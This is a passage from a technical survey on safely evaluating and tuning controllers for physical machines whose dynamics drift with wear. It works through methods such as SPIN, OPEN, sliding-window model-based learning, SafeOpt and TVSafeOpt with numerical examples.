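For example, suppose the old records predict a return of 100, the policy would now earn 90 in every episode, and the weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The correction averages −10, so the estimate is right on average even though the prediction is wrong. With 100 new episodes, the estimate has a standard error of 2. Importance sampling on the same episodes without a prediction has a standard error of 18, because the random weights multiply the whole return of 90 instead of an error of 10.

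A bad enough prediction, however, makes the estimate less accurate than using no prediction at all. If the old records had predicted 300, the standard error would be 42. Liu and colleagues therefore replace V(s0) in both places with b0 + b1·V(s0) and fit the two coefficients to the new episodes by regression. If the old prediction is uniformly too high, b0 corrects for the difference. If it is useless, b1 can fall to zero, which leaves weighted importance sampling, a standard method that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Fitting the coefficients to the same episodes that supply the correction introduces a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

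The 95 per cent interval is the estimate ± 1.96·√(S/n), where S is the sample variance of w·e over the new episodes and e is the difference between an episode's return and its corrected prediction. Liu and colleagues prove that the coverage approaches 95 per cent as n grows. In their tests on recommendation data, this was the narrowest of the intervals that had the desired coverage.

The guarantee depends on the system changing only at known times and staying constant in between. This assumption fits an actuator that a technician replaces on a recorded date, but it fits a bearing poorly because the bearing wears continuously. An unrecorded change within a period brings back the bias that the method is meant to remove. After each repair, the operator also has to run the existing controller to collect the n episodes before testing a new policy. The result then applies to the machine as it is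 now, not after later changes.

Liu and colleagues extended the method from single decisions to sequences. They tested it on a simulated tree of ten successive two-way choices, with ten recorded episodes in each period. Only the rewards changed over time, and each choice always led to the same next state, so the experiment did not test a change in the dynamics. The weights should still be valid after such a change, because all the episodes used in the correction come from the changed machine.

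### Forecasting a trend

When performance follows a trend, any average of past episodes lags behind it. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, proposed estimating the new policy's return separately for each past episode and forecasting future returns from the resulting time series. They tested this on mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. To imitate mechanical wear, they reduced the car's acceleration slightly with every episode, and over the run the tested policy's return fell from about −400 to −650. The forecasts had a root mean squared error of 17, compared with 68 for the average of all earlier estimates.

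Forecasting would also help in the earlier example of a return that falls by 0.05 per episode. A straight line fitted to 1,000 episodes predicts the next episode's return with a standard error of about 3.2 and no bias, while the best window has a root mean squared error of 5.4. This advantage depends entirely on the decline being linear.

Thomas and colleagues offered no confidence intervals or theory for their forecasts. Chandak and colleagues added intervals and built a complete safety test, called SPIN (safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings). It is meant to ensure, with probability at least 1 − α, that a new policy performs no worse than the baseline in a future episode.

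SPIN begins with an estimate, for each past episode, of what the candidate policy would have earned on the machine as it was that day. Per-decision importance sampling provides these estimates. Since each one uses a single episode, later changes to the machine do not bias it. SPIN then fits a trend by least squares:

performance in episode i = c1·φ1(i) + … + cd·φd(i) + noise.

The functions φ depend only on the episode number and are usually sines and cosines of different frequencies. Using a single constant function makes the trend a horizontal line, which assumes that the machine does not change. Putting a future episode number into the fitted formula gives the forecast.

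The formula has to hold for every policy under consideration, which is the method's weakest point. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, said they had no good intuition for what smooth performance implied about drift in the dynamics. Another questioned how many real problems would satisfy the condition.

The worn actuator shows that steady wear produces smooth changes in performance only while the machine is well inside its stable range. Suppose the actuator strength b starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a month, while the gain stays at 1.2 and the disturbances have variance 1. The average squared tilt is 1.56 when b reaches 0.5, then 2.08 and 3.40 in the next two months. A straight line through the last two values predicts 4.7 for the following month, but the true value is 12.8, and one month later the machine is unstable. A more flexible curve would come closer for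 a while, but no sum of a few sines and cosines can follow a quantity that grows without limit.

Sudden changes violate the assumption. Chandak and colleagues exclude them and warn that SPIN may not be safe when performance jumps, for example when a technician fits a new actuator. They suggest checking the trend with goodness-of-fit tests before relying on it, though no test on past data can rule out a sudden change in the future.

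### From a forecast to a safety test

The forecast also needs an interval, which is hard to estimate because the machine has only one history. Importance weights make this harder because they leave some episodes' estimates far noisier than others and occasionally produce extreme values. SPIN uses the wild bootstrap, a resampling method from econometrics. It takes the gap between each episode's estimate and the fitted trend, flips the gap's sign with probability one half, adds the result back to the trend and fits a new trend to this artificial history. An estimate that was 8 above the original trend ends up either 8 above or 8 below it, so noisy episodes stay noisy. The episodes also stay in order. SPIN repeats this many times (500 for each safety test in the experiments). It then divides each artificial forecast's error by that forecast's estimated standard error and uses the spread of the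 results to set the interval's limits.

Chandak and colleagues prove that this interval reaches the intended coverage as the number of past episodes goes to infinity, if the trend assumption holds and noise is independent across episodes. There is no guarantee for a finite history, which is all any machine has. The proof also uses a trend made of sines and cosines. Such a trend repeats, so it describes seasonal change better than wear, because a worn bearing does not recover by itself.

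Choosing the candidate policy creates another source of error. If 100 policies are all slightly worse than the baseline and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99 per cent. An algorithm that searches for the policy with the best test result tends to select one that passed by luck. SPIN therefore divides the recorded episodes into two sets. It uses one set to search for the policy with the highest lower bound on future performance, and the other to test that policy.

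The baseline's future performance is uncertain too, so SPIN installs the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's future performance exceeds the upper bound on the baseline's. Each bound has an error probability of α/2, so the chance that either is wrong is at most α. If the candidate's forecast is 95 with a lower bound of 89, and the baseline's is 85 with an upper bound of 90, SPIN keeps the baseline because 89 is below 90, even though the candidate's forecast is ten points higher.

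After each decision, SPIN runs the chosen policy for a few more episodes, adds them to the records and searches again. To save data, it reuses old test episodes in later tests. This weakens the separation between searching and testing, because earlier test results influenced which policy is running. Chandak and colleagues argue from their experiments that the resulting error can be negligible compared with the error from assuming a fixed system.

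### How often SPIN installed a worse policy

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system in which a user's interest in each product varied with the seasons. The baseline was close to the best policy for the starting conditions, and the target for α was 5 per cent. They compared SPIN with a similar test that assumes a fixed system and with a version that forecasts performance but has no safety test. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method chose a policy worse than the baseline, averaged over a wide range of settings.

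| Method | No drift | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes a fixed system | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecasting without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

SPIN stayed close to its target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. This may be partly because Chandak and colleagues deliberately included settings in which the fitted trend was too simple to match the true one. Dividing the data differently changed the rates only a little. With three-quarters of the episodes reserved for the search, the rates were 3.6, 5.1 and 5.4 per cent.

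The test that assumes a fixed system failed most often under the slowest drift because its intervals were then narrow enough for new policies to pass. A policy could pass on its average over past seasons and still be worse than the baseline in the next one. The gains over the baseline fit this account. On a normalised scale, the fixed-system test gained 0.12 at speed 1 and only 0.07 at speeds 2 and 3, while SPIN gained 0.28, 0.21 and 0.18. With no drift, the fixed-system test gained 0.85 and SPIN 0.62, so guarding against drift reduced the gain when the system was fixed.

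The second experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each episode was one day for a virtual patient. The policy set insulin doses using a standard formula with two adjustable numbers, and the baseline was close to the best setting for the patient's initial condition. Chandak and colleagues made the patient's response to insulin, among other things, swing between two known configurations. Because the body's response is nonlinear, a policy's performance may not follow the fitted trend exactly, but SPIN still kept its failure rate near 5 per cent. The fixed-system test achieved a similar average gain but often selected worse policies, whose losses cancelled out the benefit of the better policies it sometimes found.

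The diabetes result is encouraging because it came from a setting where the trend assumption held only roughly. But the body's parameters moved smoothly between two fixed settings, and neither experiment included a sudden change.

### Drift caused by the controller

SPIN also assumes that the drift has outside causes. If a machine wears with use, the recorded trend depends on the policy that was running and may not continue under a new one. If the walking or running robot described earlier mostly ran during data collection, the wear from running also lowers the estimated return of walking over that period. A forecast based on this trend predicts that walking will keep getting worse, even though switching to walking would stop the wear.

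In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak and colleagues correct for this by applying importance weights twice. One set of weights estimates what the new policy would have earned in the next episode. The other, from the current episode, corrects for the wear the new policy would have caused before that next episode began. The method, called OPEN, uses the results to learn how performance in one episode depends on performance in the previous one, then applies this relationship repeatedly to forecast future performance.

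The second correction leaves little usable data. If the robot walked on a randomly chosen 20 per cent of days and ran on the rest, only pairs of consecutive walking days show how walking performance changes after a day of walking. These make up 4 per cent of all pairs of consecutive days, or about 15 in a year of records, and each has a combined weight of 25.

Noise in the estimates also distorts the fitted relationship, because in ordinary regression, noise in the input variable pulls the slope towards zero. If true performance varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5 and the importance-sampling noise has a standard deviation of 50, the slope shrinks to about 1 per cent of its true value. OPEN reduces this error with an instrumental variable, a second quantity that is correlated with the input but not with its noise. OPEN predicts each episode's performance from the previous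 episode's estimate and uses the prediction as the input. When the true relationships are linear, the fitted relationship converges to the correct one as data accumulate.

OPEN assumes that the way performance responds to a policy stays fixed, and that past performance contains enough information to predict the next change. It does not assume a smooth trend in time. A robot whose return falls a little with each day of running fits these assumptions, but a gearbox with a growing crack may not, because it can perform normally until it breaks.

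The tests used a mountain car whose acceleration decayed in proportion to its average speed, so that hard driving caused more wear, a simulated air-ambulance service whose vehicles slowed down with use, and the diabetes simulator again. OPEN generally predicted future returns more accurately than methods that did not account for drift or accounted only for drift from outside causes, although its errors could be large when the drift was fast. OPEN produces a single number without a confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues write that "using it as-is in safety critical settings would be irresponsible". They acknowledge that a practitioner may have to choose between intervals that assume a fixed system and an estimate that allows for drift but has no interval.

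### Records from the same season

Fitting a trend to the episode number alone ignores much of what an engineer may know about the causes of change. A cooling plant's load depends on the time of year, so last January's records may be a better guide to next January than those from October. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use such regularities to evaluate policies for a chosen future date. They label each record with a time feature, such as the month or the day of the week. Each record's weight is then

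[1 if its feature matches the target date, otherwise 0] / [share of records with that feature] × [ratio of action probabilities].

If the feature is the month and records are spread evenly over a year, then for a target date in January, January's records get an extra factor of 12 and all others get zero. As in the doubly robust estimator, the weight multiplies the difference between the observed reward and a prediction, and the prediction for the target date is then added back. But no data exist from the target period, so the correction comes from earlier dates with the same feature.

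The formula for the bias includes the assumption about drift. Any difference between last January and next January, such as a year of wear on the plant's compressor, biases the estimate unless the prediction accounts for it. Finer features, such as weeks instead of months, make the matching dates more alike but leave fewer records for each week.

In a synthetic test with eight seasons, the method was more accurate than fitting a trend and than methods that assume a fixed system. Its advantage disappeared when the seasons explained little of the change in rewards. Shimizu and colleagues also trained policies on a month of logs from the video app Kuaishou and evaluated them on the following month. Their policy achieved an average watch ratio (viewing time divided by video length) of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for trend fitting and 1.48 for the best method that assumed a fixed system. These differences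 are modest relative to the standard deviations over ten runs, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. Both tests involved single decisions, not sequences of control actions.

### Random commands and long episodes

None of these experiments used a physical machine. The real data came from marketing, films, music, bookmarks and videos, and the rest came from simulators. The two simulated mountain cars are the closest to a machine that wears, but the studies that used them measured only prediction accuracy. SPIN's failure rates, the most direct evidence that a test can reject unsafe policies under drift, come from the recommendation and diabetes simulators.

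Importance sampling is also harder to apply to a physical controller than to a recommender, because it needs random variation in the recorded actions. A recommender can show random items with little harm, but randomly varying a motor's commands disturbs the machine. For the new actuator at its cancelling gain, adding random variation with half the standard deviation of the disturbances raises the average squared tilt by 25 per cent.

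The greater obstacle is the length of an episode. A trajectory's weight is the product of one ratio per step, and a controller that acts 100 times a second takes 200 steps in two seconds. If the new policy is only 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each recorded action, the weight after 200 steps is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. If it is 0.9 times as likely each time, the weight is less than one billionth. The average weight over all possible episodes is still 1, but nearly all of that comes from episodes so rare that the records are unlikely to contain any.

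Suppose both policies draw their commands from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the new policy's mean command is always higher by a fraction h of that standard deviation. Over T steps, the mean squared weight is then e^(h²·T), and dividing the number of recorded episodes by this figure gives roughly the number they are equivalent to. With h = 0.5, 1,000 episodes of ten steps are equivalent to about 80, and 200 steps leave practically no information. With h = 0.1, the number falls by a factor of only 7 over 200 steps. But if the operator halves the standard deviation to protect the machine, the same shift in the mean command becomes h = 0.2, and the factor rises to nearly 3,000.

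Per-decision weighting helps with early rewards in an episode but not late ones, and a good prediction shrinks the quantity that the weights multiply, but neither stops the weights from growing. This growth affects even SPIN's asymptotic guarantee, because its proof requires the weights to have an upper limit. They have one if every action has a minimum probability, but with a minimum of 0.1 and 20 steps, that limit can be as high as 10^20. The intervals may therefore need far more episodes to become reliable than any machine could run in its working life.

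Randomising the controller once per episode instead of at every step avoids the product. An operator could choose the gain each morning from 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 with equal probability and keep it all day. For a new policy that always uses 1.3, a third of the days have a weight of 3 and the rest have a weight of zero, however many steps a day contains. Each day becomes a single decision, which is the case the recommendation methods were designed for. However, the evaluation is limited to gains the operator has already tried. These records give no estimate for a gain of 2.4, so the operator would have to run the machine at that gain to get one.

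## Discounting old data and shrinking the safe set

A model of the dynamics can predict the effect of an untried gain. For the actuator, records made at a gain of 1.2 are enough to estimate b, which determines how the machine will respond to a gain of 2.4. This approach needs no importance weights, but the model must describe the machine as it is now and have a reliable margin of error.

### Error bars that ignore age

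When the form of the dynamics is unknown, engineers often use a Gaussian process. They begin by choosing a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, where an input is a state together with an action. Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of records, k(z) the list of kernel values between a new input z and each record, y the list of recorded outputs and v the variance of the noise. Then

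prediction at z = k(z)ᵀ(K + v·I)⁻¹y

variance at z = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + v·I)⁻¹k(z),

where I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded outputs, and the variance shrinks when there are records similar to z.

Suppose the kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, v is 0.25, and the data consist of four records at one input. At that input, the prediction is 0.94 times the average of the four outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. At a second input, whose kernel value with the first is 0.5, the prediction is 0.47 times the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

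These formulas don't use the dates of the records, so four records from last year give the same standard deviation, 0.24, as four from this morning. If wear has since moved the true value by 1, the prediction from last year's records is off by about four standard deviations.

Iten and colleagues add the missing error to the interval. If the model uses only the latest p episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error at every input and in every episode is at most

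β × (standard deviation) + ξ × (total drift over those p episodes).

The first term is the usual interval for a fixed function. Its multiplier β grows with the noise, the required confidence and B, an assumed limit on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This RKHS norm is larger for functions that take larger values or vary more sharply. The same norm measures the drift from one episode to the next, and the variation budget limits the sum of these changes.

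If kernel values never exceed 1, the multiplier of the drift is

ξ = 2·√(p·(1 + v)·γ)/v,

where γ, the information gain, measures how much p episodes of data could reveal about the function. Take v = 1, γ = 3 and a drift of 0.01 per episode. With 20 retained episodes, the total drift is 0.2, ξ is about 22 and the second term is 4.4. With five episodes it is 0.55. Cutting the memory to a quarter divides the term by eight, because both the total drift and its multiplier fall.

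The multiplier is very conservative. If all the records come from a single input, drift can shift the prediction at that input by at most the total drift, which is 0.2 in this example. The term of 4.4 is therefore a better guide to how the error grows with memory than to its size on a particular machine.

### Two ways to forget

The two algorithms that Iten and colleagues propose differ only in how they delete data. R-OMBRL empties the buffer every H episodes, so performance can dip until new records accumulate. SW-OMBRL keeps a sliding window of the latest w episodes, so the amount of data always stays about the same.

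Both algorithms choose policies optimistically (the O in their names). In each episode they look for the policy with the highest value of

predicted return + λ × (expected sum of standard deviations along the trajectory).

The second part is a bonus for visiting states and actions that the model describes poorly. It makes the learner explore, and λ sets how much.

The drift term does not appear in this formula. Iten and colleagues show that it contributes the same amount to the error in predicted return for every policy, so it cannot change which policy ranks best. A safety guarantee would have to include it, lowering each policy's guaranteed return by that amount. The amount is large because the bound multiplies the drift by the square of the episode length. With 100 steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1, noise of variance 1 and ξ as small as 1, a total drift of 0.01 gives a possible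 error of 100, the whole range of the return.

What the analysis does limit is dynamic regret, the reward lost against the policy that would have been best in each episode. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, over N episodes both algorithms satisfy

dynamic regret ≤ N·√(γ³/p) + γ·p^(3/2)·P,

where p is the reset period or the window length and P is the variation budget. The first term is the cost of learning from few data and falls as the memory gets longer. The second is the cost of stale data. With N = 1,200, P = 1, and γ and all constants set to 1, the two terms trade off as follows.

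| Episodes remembered | Cost of few data | Cost of stale data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 537 | 11 | 548 |
| 20 | 268 | 89 | 358 |
| 100 | 120 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| 1,200 (everything) | 35 | 41,569 | 41,604 |

A memory of 20 episodes gives the smallest sum. If the machine drifts four times as much, the best memory falls to 10 episodes. When γ is constant, the best memory is √(N/(3P)), so choosing it requires knowing the total drift in advance.

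Iten and colleagues instead let the reset period grow roughly with √N, regardless of the drift. The average loss per episode then tends to zero if, for example, the total drift grows only as fast as the logarithm of N. A bearing that wears at a steady rate does not meet this condition, because its total drift is proportional to N. Even with the best fixed memory, the formula then gives a constant average loss proportional to the fourth root of the wear rate, so wear that is 16 times slower only halves the loss. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) likewise notes that in the simpler problem of optimising a changing function, the average loss generally cannot vanish while the function keeps changing.

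Iten and colleagues conclude that a learner has to limit the influence of old data. Their evidence that keeping all the data fails in practice comes from experiments. Their regret bound alone does not establish the conclusion, because a method's actual regret can be well below its upper bound.

### From a pendulum to a model car

The first experiment used Gaussian process models on a simulated pendulum. From episode 10 on, the motor's maximum torque was half its original value. Over five runs, the regret of a learner that kept all its data grew linearly after the change, while the learners with resets and windows adapted.

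For larger simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, Iten and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and used the disagreement among them as the standard deviation. Actuator strength decayed exponentially towards 20 to 30 per cent of its original value. All methods performed similarly before the decay began, but afterwards the learner that kept all its data accumulated substantially more regret than the others.

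The memory length that worked ranged from 20 episodes for the pendulum to 1,200 for a two-legged walker. Iten and colleagues tuned it for each robot, which is possible in a simulator but not on a machine that will wear out only once. In these larger simulations, the two new methods also periodically moved their network weights part of the way back towards random values, so the difference from the baseline does not come from the buffer alone.

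The hardware experiment avoided this complication. A radio-controlled race car learned to turn and park at a target. At full power, it did this by sliding sideways. After episode 14, its maximum throttle fell to 25 per cent over three episodes, which was too little for the slide. Over six runs per method, the car that periodically emptied its buffer adapted better and earned higher returns than the car that kept all its data. In the example runs after 30 episodes, the first car parked normally, while the second did not complete the manoeuvre.

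The reset period was 15 episodes, so the first reset came at a favourable time, just after the throttle began to fall. If the last reset had come at episode 10, the learner would have mixed records from both conditions until episode 25. The car experiment did not test the sliding window, which does not depend on timing in this way.

Neither algorithm has a mechanism to keep the car away from walls while it learns. The regret bound measures lost reward, and rewards have a fixed maximum, so an episode that wrecks the machine counts as no worse than any other episode without reward. The analysis then assumes that the next episode starts with the machine intact. Optimistic exploration adds to the danger because it gives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and just after a reset, when the model has the least data, almost every state is unfamiliar.

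### Giving each record a date

A sliding window gives each record full weight until the algorithm deletes it. A more gradual method includes time in the kernel, so that two inputs become less similar as the time between them grows. Most research on this method is about tuning a few numbers in an existing controller, such as its gains, which is a smaller problem than learning a whole policy.

The usual tool for that problem is Bayesian optimisation, which models performance as a Gaussian process over the possible settings. It tries one setting on the plant, updates the model, and uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next setting. Sliding windows work here too, and *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) uses one to correct drift in optical equipment.

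*On Controller Tuning with Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Brunzema, von Rohr and Trimpe, 2022) compares two ways of adding time to the kernel. In the standard one, the prediction drifts back towards the value assumed before any data arrived. With the paper's forgetting factor of 0.03, it gets halfway there in about 46 steps without new data. In the other, the prediction stays the same and its variance grows by a fixed amount per step.

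The difference matters most for settings that performed badly. If the prediction for an unstable gain returns to an average value, the algorithm no longer rules that gain out and tries it again. But friction in a bearing, for example, usually rises and stays high, so the old result is still a good guide, though less certain. Returning to the average would make sense if changes tended to reverse themselves.

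Brunzema and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with friction in the pole's bearing rising several-fold between steps 50 and 100. They ran each method 25 times for 300 steps. When tuning two gains, the standard method tried an average of 11.7 unstable controllers per run, compared with 2.0 for the method whose variance grows. The standard method had a regret of 266, compared with 86 for the other. Keeping the initially optimal controller throughout gave a regret of 164, so the standard method did worse than no tuning.

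With four gains, even the better method tried 4.3 unstable controllers per run, and its regret of 242 was also worse than leaving the controller unchanged. These comparisons omit the steps with unstable controllers, which favours the method that tried more of them. In the two-gain problem, assuming that cost is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the gains eliminated unstable trials for both methods. The assumption holds for this type of control problem but may not hold for a plant with other objectives.

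### Tuning inside a certified set

Even two unstable controllers per run would be too many on most physical machines. Safe Bayesian optimisation searches only settings that the data already support as safe. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) examines SafeOpt critically.

SafeOpt needs a measurable safety quantity, such as a limit minus the largest tilt in a run, that is zero or more when a setting is safe. It also needs at least one setting that is safe to begin with. From the Gaussian process it computes a lower bound for every candidate,

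lower bound = prediction − β × (standard deviation),

and it treats a setting as safe only if the bound supports this. It can also extend the certificate to neighbouring settings if the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant, meaning the most that the safety quantity can change per unit change in the setting.

Within this set, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain of the settings that might be the best or might enlarge the set if tried. On a fixed plant, the set can keep growing as data accumulate. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) learns the dynamics instead of tuning a few parameters. It explicitly assumes that each new safe set contains the previous one, which does not hold for a plant that wears.

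Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the β required by the theory with a constant, usually 2. In their numerical experiments, true values fell outside the resulting intervals even in mild conditions without drift. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) makes the same criticism of most safe tuning algorithms. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* justifies a constant multiplier under one model of drift, but only for a guarantee on regret.

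Even the correct β leaves part of the problem unsolved, because its formula contains B, an upper bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers cannot currently derive such a bound from what they know about a plant, and their experiments show significant safety violations when the bound is wrong. The interval of Iten and colleagues depends on the same norm twice, once for the size of the dynamics and once for their drift.

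### Widen, intersect, subtract

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, which extends SafeOpt to plants that change. TVSafeOpt also assumes that, at any setting, the safety quantity changes by at most a known amount L from one step to the next, though L can differ between steps.

The algorithm keeps an interval for the safety quantity at each setting and updates these intervals at every step. It first widens the old interval by L in both directions, since the true value may have moved that far. It then computes a new interval from a Gaussian process with time in its kernel and keeps only the overlap between the new interval and the widened one. If the old interval was 0.30 to 0.70 and L is 0.05, the widened interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75. A new estimate of 0.35 to 0.90 reduces this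 to 0.35 to 0.75. A wider estimate of −0.20 to 1.10 leaves the widened interval unchanged.

Finally the algorithm decides which settings to certify. A setting stays in the safe set if its lower bound is at least L, which leaves room for one more step of change. A neighbour of a safe setting also qualifies if

lower bound − (Lipschitz constant) × (distance) − L ≥ 0.

Suppose a setting has a lower bound of 0.30, L is 0.05, and no informative data arrive from then on. The bound falls by 0.05 at each step. After five steps it equals L, so the setting is still certified. At the sixth step the bound reaches zero and the algorithm drops the setting, even though nothing has shown it to be unsafe.

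The certified neighbourhood shrinks with each step without data. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, the original bound of 0.30 certifies neighbours up to 0.125 away. After one such step the radius is 0.10, and after five it is zero.

This expiry limits the size of the safe set the algorithm can maintain. Suppose each trial restores the lower bound at its own setting to 0.30 but gives no information about settings far away. With one trial per step, the algorithm can keep five widely separated settings certified by trying each in turn. If L doubles to 0.10, certificates last only two steps, so the algorithm can keep only two settings certified. Each trial also requires running the plant for a while, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that this wears it.

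Li and colleagues prove that, with joint probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set meets every constraint at every step of the run. Besides the limits on change, this guarantee requires a correct limit on the RKHS norm, which Fiedler and colleagues say engineers cannot supply.

The performance guarantee is much weaker. It applies only when the plant has stopped changing for a time, and it compares the result with the best setting the algorithm could reach while keeping a safety margin as large as the sum of all past changes. With L = 0.05, that sum is 1 after 20 steps. If the safety quantity can never exceed 1, the comparison then covers only the settings the engineer supplied at the start.

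### A moving disc and a set of compressors

In Li and colleagues' synthetic test, the safe region is a disc of radius 1 in a plane of two parameters. The disc moves out and back by a distance of 1 every 50 steps. All the algorithms start from a single safe setting, but by step 30 the disc no longer contains it. An algorithm that kept its starting point as a permanent fallback would then be relying on an unsafe setting.

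Li and colleagues compared the sets of settings that each algorithm certified as safe at steps 30, 100 and 170. TVSafeOpt's sets lay inside the true safe region each time, while SafeOpt's contained multiple unsafe settings. An event-triggered version of SafeOpt, which restarts when it detects a change, also certified multiple unsafe settings because it missed small changes.

Other methods that include time in the kernel also guarantee safety, but they treat each moment as a separate problem and need a setting known to be safe at each one. TVSafeOpt needs one only at the start. This is an advantage in the moving disc example, where a setting known to be safe at step 0 is no help at step 30.

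The second test covered about 80 days of gas compressor operation. Li and colleagues measured what share of each certified set was actually unsafe and what share of the true safe region it covered, averaging the results over ten runs with different starting sets. TVSafeOpt included far fewer unsafe settings than either SafeOpt or a third method, which they call approximate optimisation, but it covered less of the safe region.

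These measures require knowing the true safety of every setting on every day, which is possible only in a simulation. They also count the settings an algorithm would accept, not the violations that occurred when it chose one. An algorithm could accept many unsafe settings and happen to try few of them, though an operator would have little reason to rely on that.

### Who supplies the rate of change

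Li and colleagues say that TVSafeOpt works without a predefined description of the changes. An engineer does not have to specify which way the safety quantity will move or when, but must still supply the limit L. This limit must hold at every candidate setting, including untried ones.

For the actuator, L can come from knowledge of the hardware. Let the safety quantity be

1 − |1.2 − b·k|,

which is positive when the loop is stable. If b changes by d, this quantity changes by at most k·d. With gains of up to 4 and wear of at most 0.01 per day, L is 0.04 per day. The most sensitive candidate sets the limit for all of them, so including high gains in the search shortens the certificates of low ones.

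On a worn machine with b = 0.5, a gain of 2.4 has a safety quantity of 1. If the lower bound on that quantity is 0.9, the gain remains certified for 21 days without new data. If a technician replaces the actuator during those days, the true value drops to −0.2 at once, but the algorithm continues to certify the gain. The next trial at that gain would make the machine unstable and so reveal the error.

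To allow for the repair every day, the engineer would have to set L to 2, because the safety quantity can change by that much at a gain of 4. The quantity never exceeds 1, so no gain would qualify as safe. If the engineer knows the date of the repair, L can be 2 for that day and 0.04 otherwise. The algorithm then drops every gain from the safe set on the day of the repair and stops. The engineer can restart it from a gain that is safe on the new actuator, such as 1.2.

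A drift limit that is only moderately too low also causes violations. In the earlier example, the setting had a lower bound of 0.30. If its true value is also 0.30 but falls by 0.10 per step instead of the assumed 0.05, then after four steps the true value is −0.10 while the algorithm's lower bound is 0.10. The algorithm still certifies the setting at the fourth and fifth steps, although the setting is unsafe at both.

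A correct Gaussian process does not protect against this mistake. The algorithm keeps only the overlap between the widened old interval and the new one, so if the old interval is widened too little, the overlap can exclude the true value even when the new interval contains it. If the two intervals do not overlap at all, at least one assumption is wrong. But an error can be detected this way only with an informative new estimate, and the certificates that have gone longest without one are the most doubtful.

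*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) similarly assumes that the constraints in an optimisation problem change by at most a fixed amount per step. It tightens each constraint so that the next decision will still satisfy it. The paper notes that safety may be impossible to guarantee after a large, abrupt change.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method for a fixed plant, LoSBO, that avoids the RKHS norm. Its safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit E on the noise, both of which engineers can more often justify from physics or detailed simulation. The same reasoning extends to slow change. A measurement y that is a steps old would certify a setting at a given distance if

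y − E − (Lipschitz constant) × (distance) − L·a ≥ 0.

With y = 0.50, E = 0.10 and L = 0.05, the certificate at the measured setting lasts eight steps. The engineer would still have to supply L, but could drop the assumption about the norm.

Part of the problem goes away if the cause of the change can be measured. A controller for a cooling system can treat the outdoor temperature as another input to the model and compare days with similar weather, however far apart they are. *Violation-aware contextual Bayesian optimization for controller performance optimization with unmodeled constraints* tunes controllers under changing ambient conditions in this way, but it allows a limited amount of constraint violation so that performance improves faster. The approach doesn't help with causes that can't be measured, such as wear inside a sealed bearing.

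*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) estimates part of the change from data. It sets safety bounds from past prediction errors, weighted to account for sudden or gradual shifts in the mix of cases. The paper applies this method to medical treatment, where it can return to the standard of care, and aims to limit safety violations to a chosen rate rather than prevent them all. The weights correct for a change in the mix of patients, which corresponds to a change in a physical system's operating statistics. Correcting for a change in how the same patient responds would require a further assumption.

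### When no setting remains

The safe set can become empty either because no candidate is safe any longer or because the lower bounds have become too conservative to certify those that are. TVSafeOpt stops in both cases, since continuing would mean trying a setting not certified as safe.

The plant keeps running after the algorithm stops, so it still needs a setting, such as a set point for a compressor or gains for a flying drone. The last setting tried is a poor choice because its certificate has just expired along with all the others. The theorem covers only settings in the safe set, so it gives no guarantee for any setting when the set is empty.

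The engineer therefore has to provide another controller in advance and justify its safety by other means. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe tested such an arrangement on real quadcopters in *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters*, with a backup controller that takes over when the data no longer fit the model. But a backup can also become unsafe when the machine changes, as the starting point did in the moving-disc test. The tuning data cannot show that the backup will remain safe, because they came from the machine before the change.

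## Robust and adaptive control: bounding the change or tracking it

Control theory has two long-established approaches to designing a controller for a machine that will change. Robust control assumes a range of possible machines and looks for one controller that works on all of them. Adaptive control adjusts the controller to fit the machine as the machine runs.

### One controller for a whole range

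Take the actuator again, with x(next) = 1.2x + b·u + w. Suppose the tilt x must stay between −1 and 1, the disturbance w stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and the controller does not know the actuator strength b. The hardest states are the two ends of the interval. At x = 1 the tilt would grow to 1.2 without control, and the disturbance can add or subtract 0.1. If the command is u = −v, the next tilt is within the limits for every disturbance only if

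0.3 ≤ b·v ≤ 2.1.

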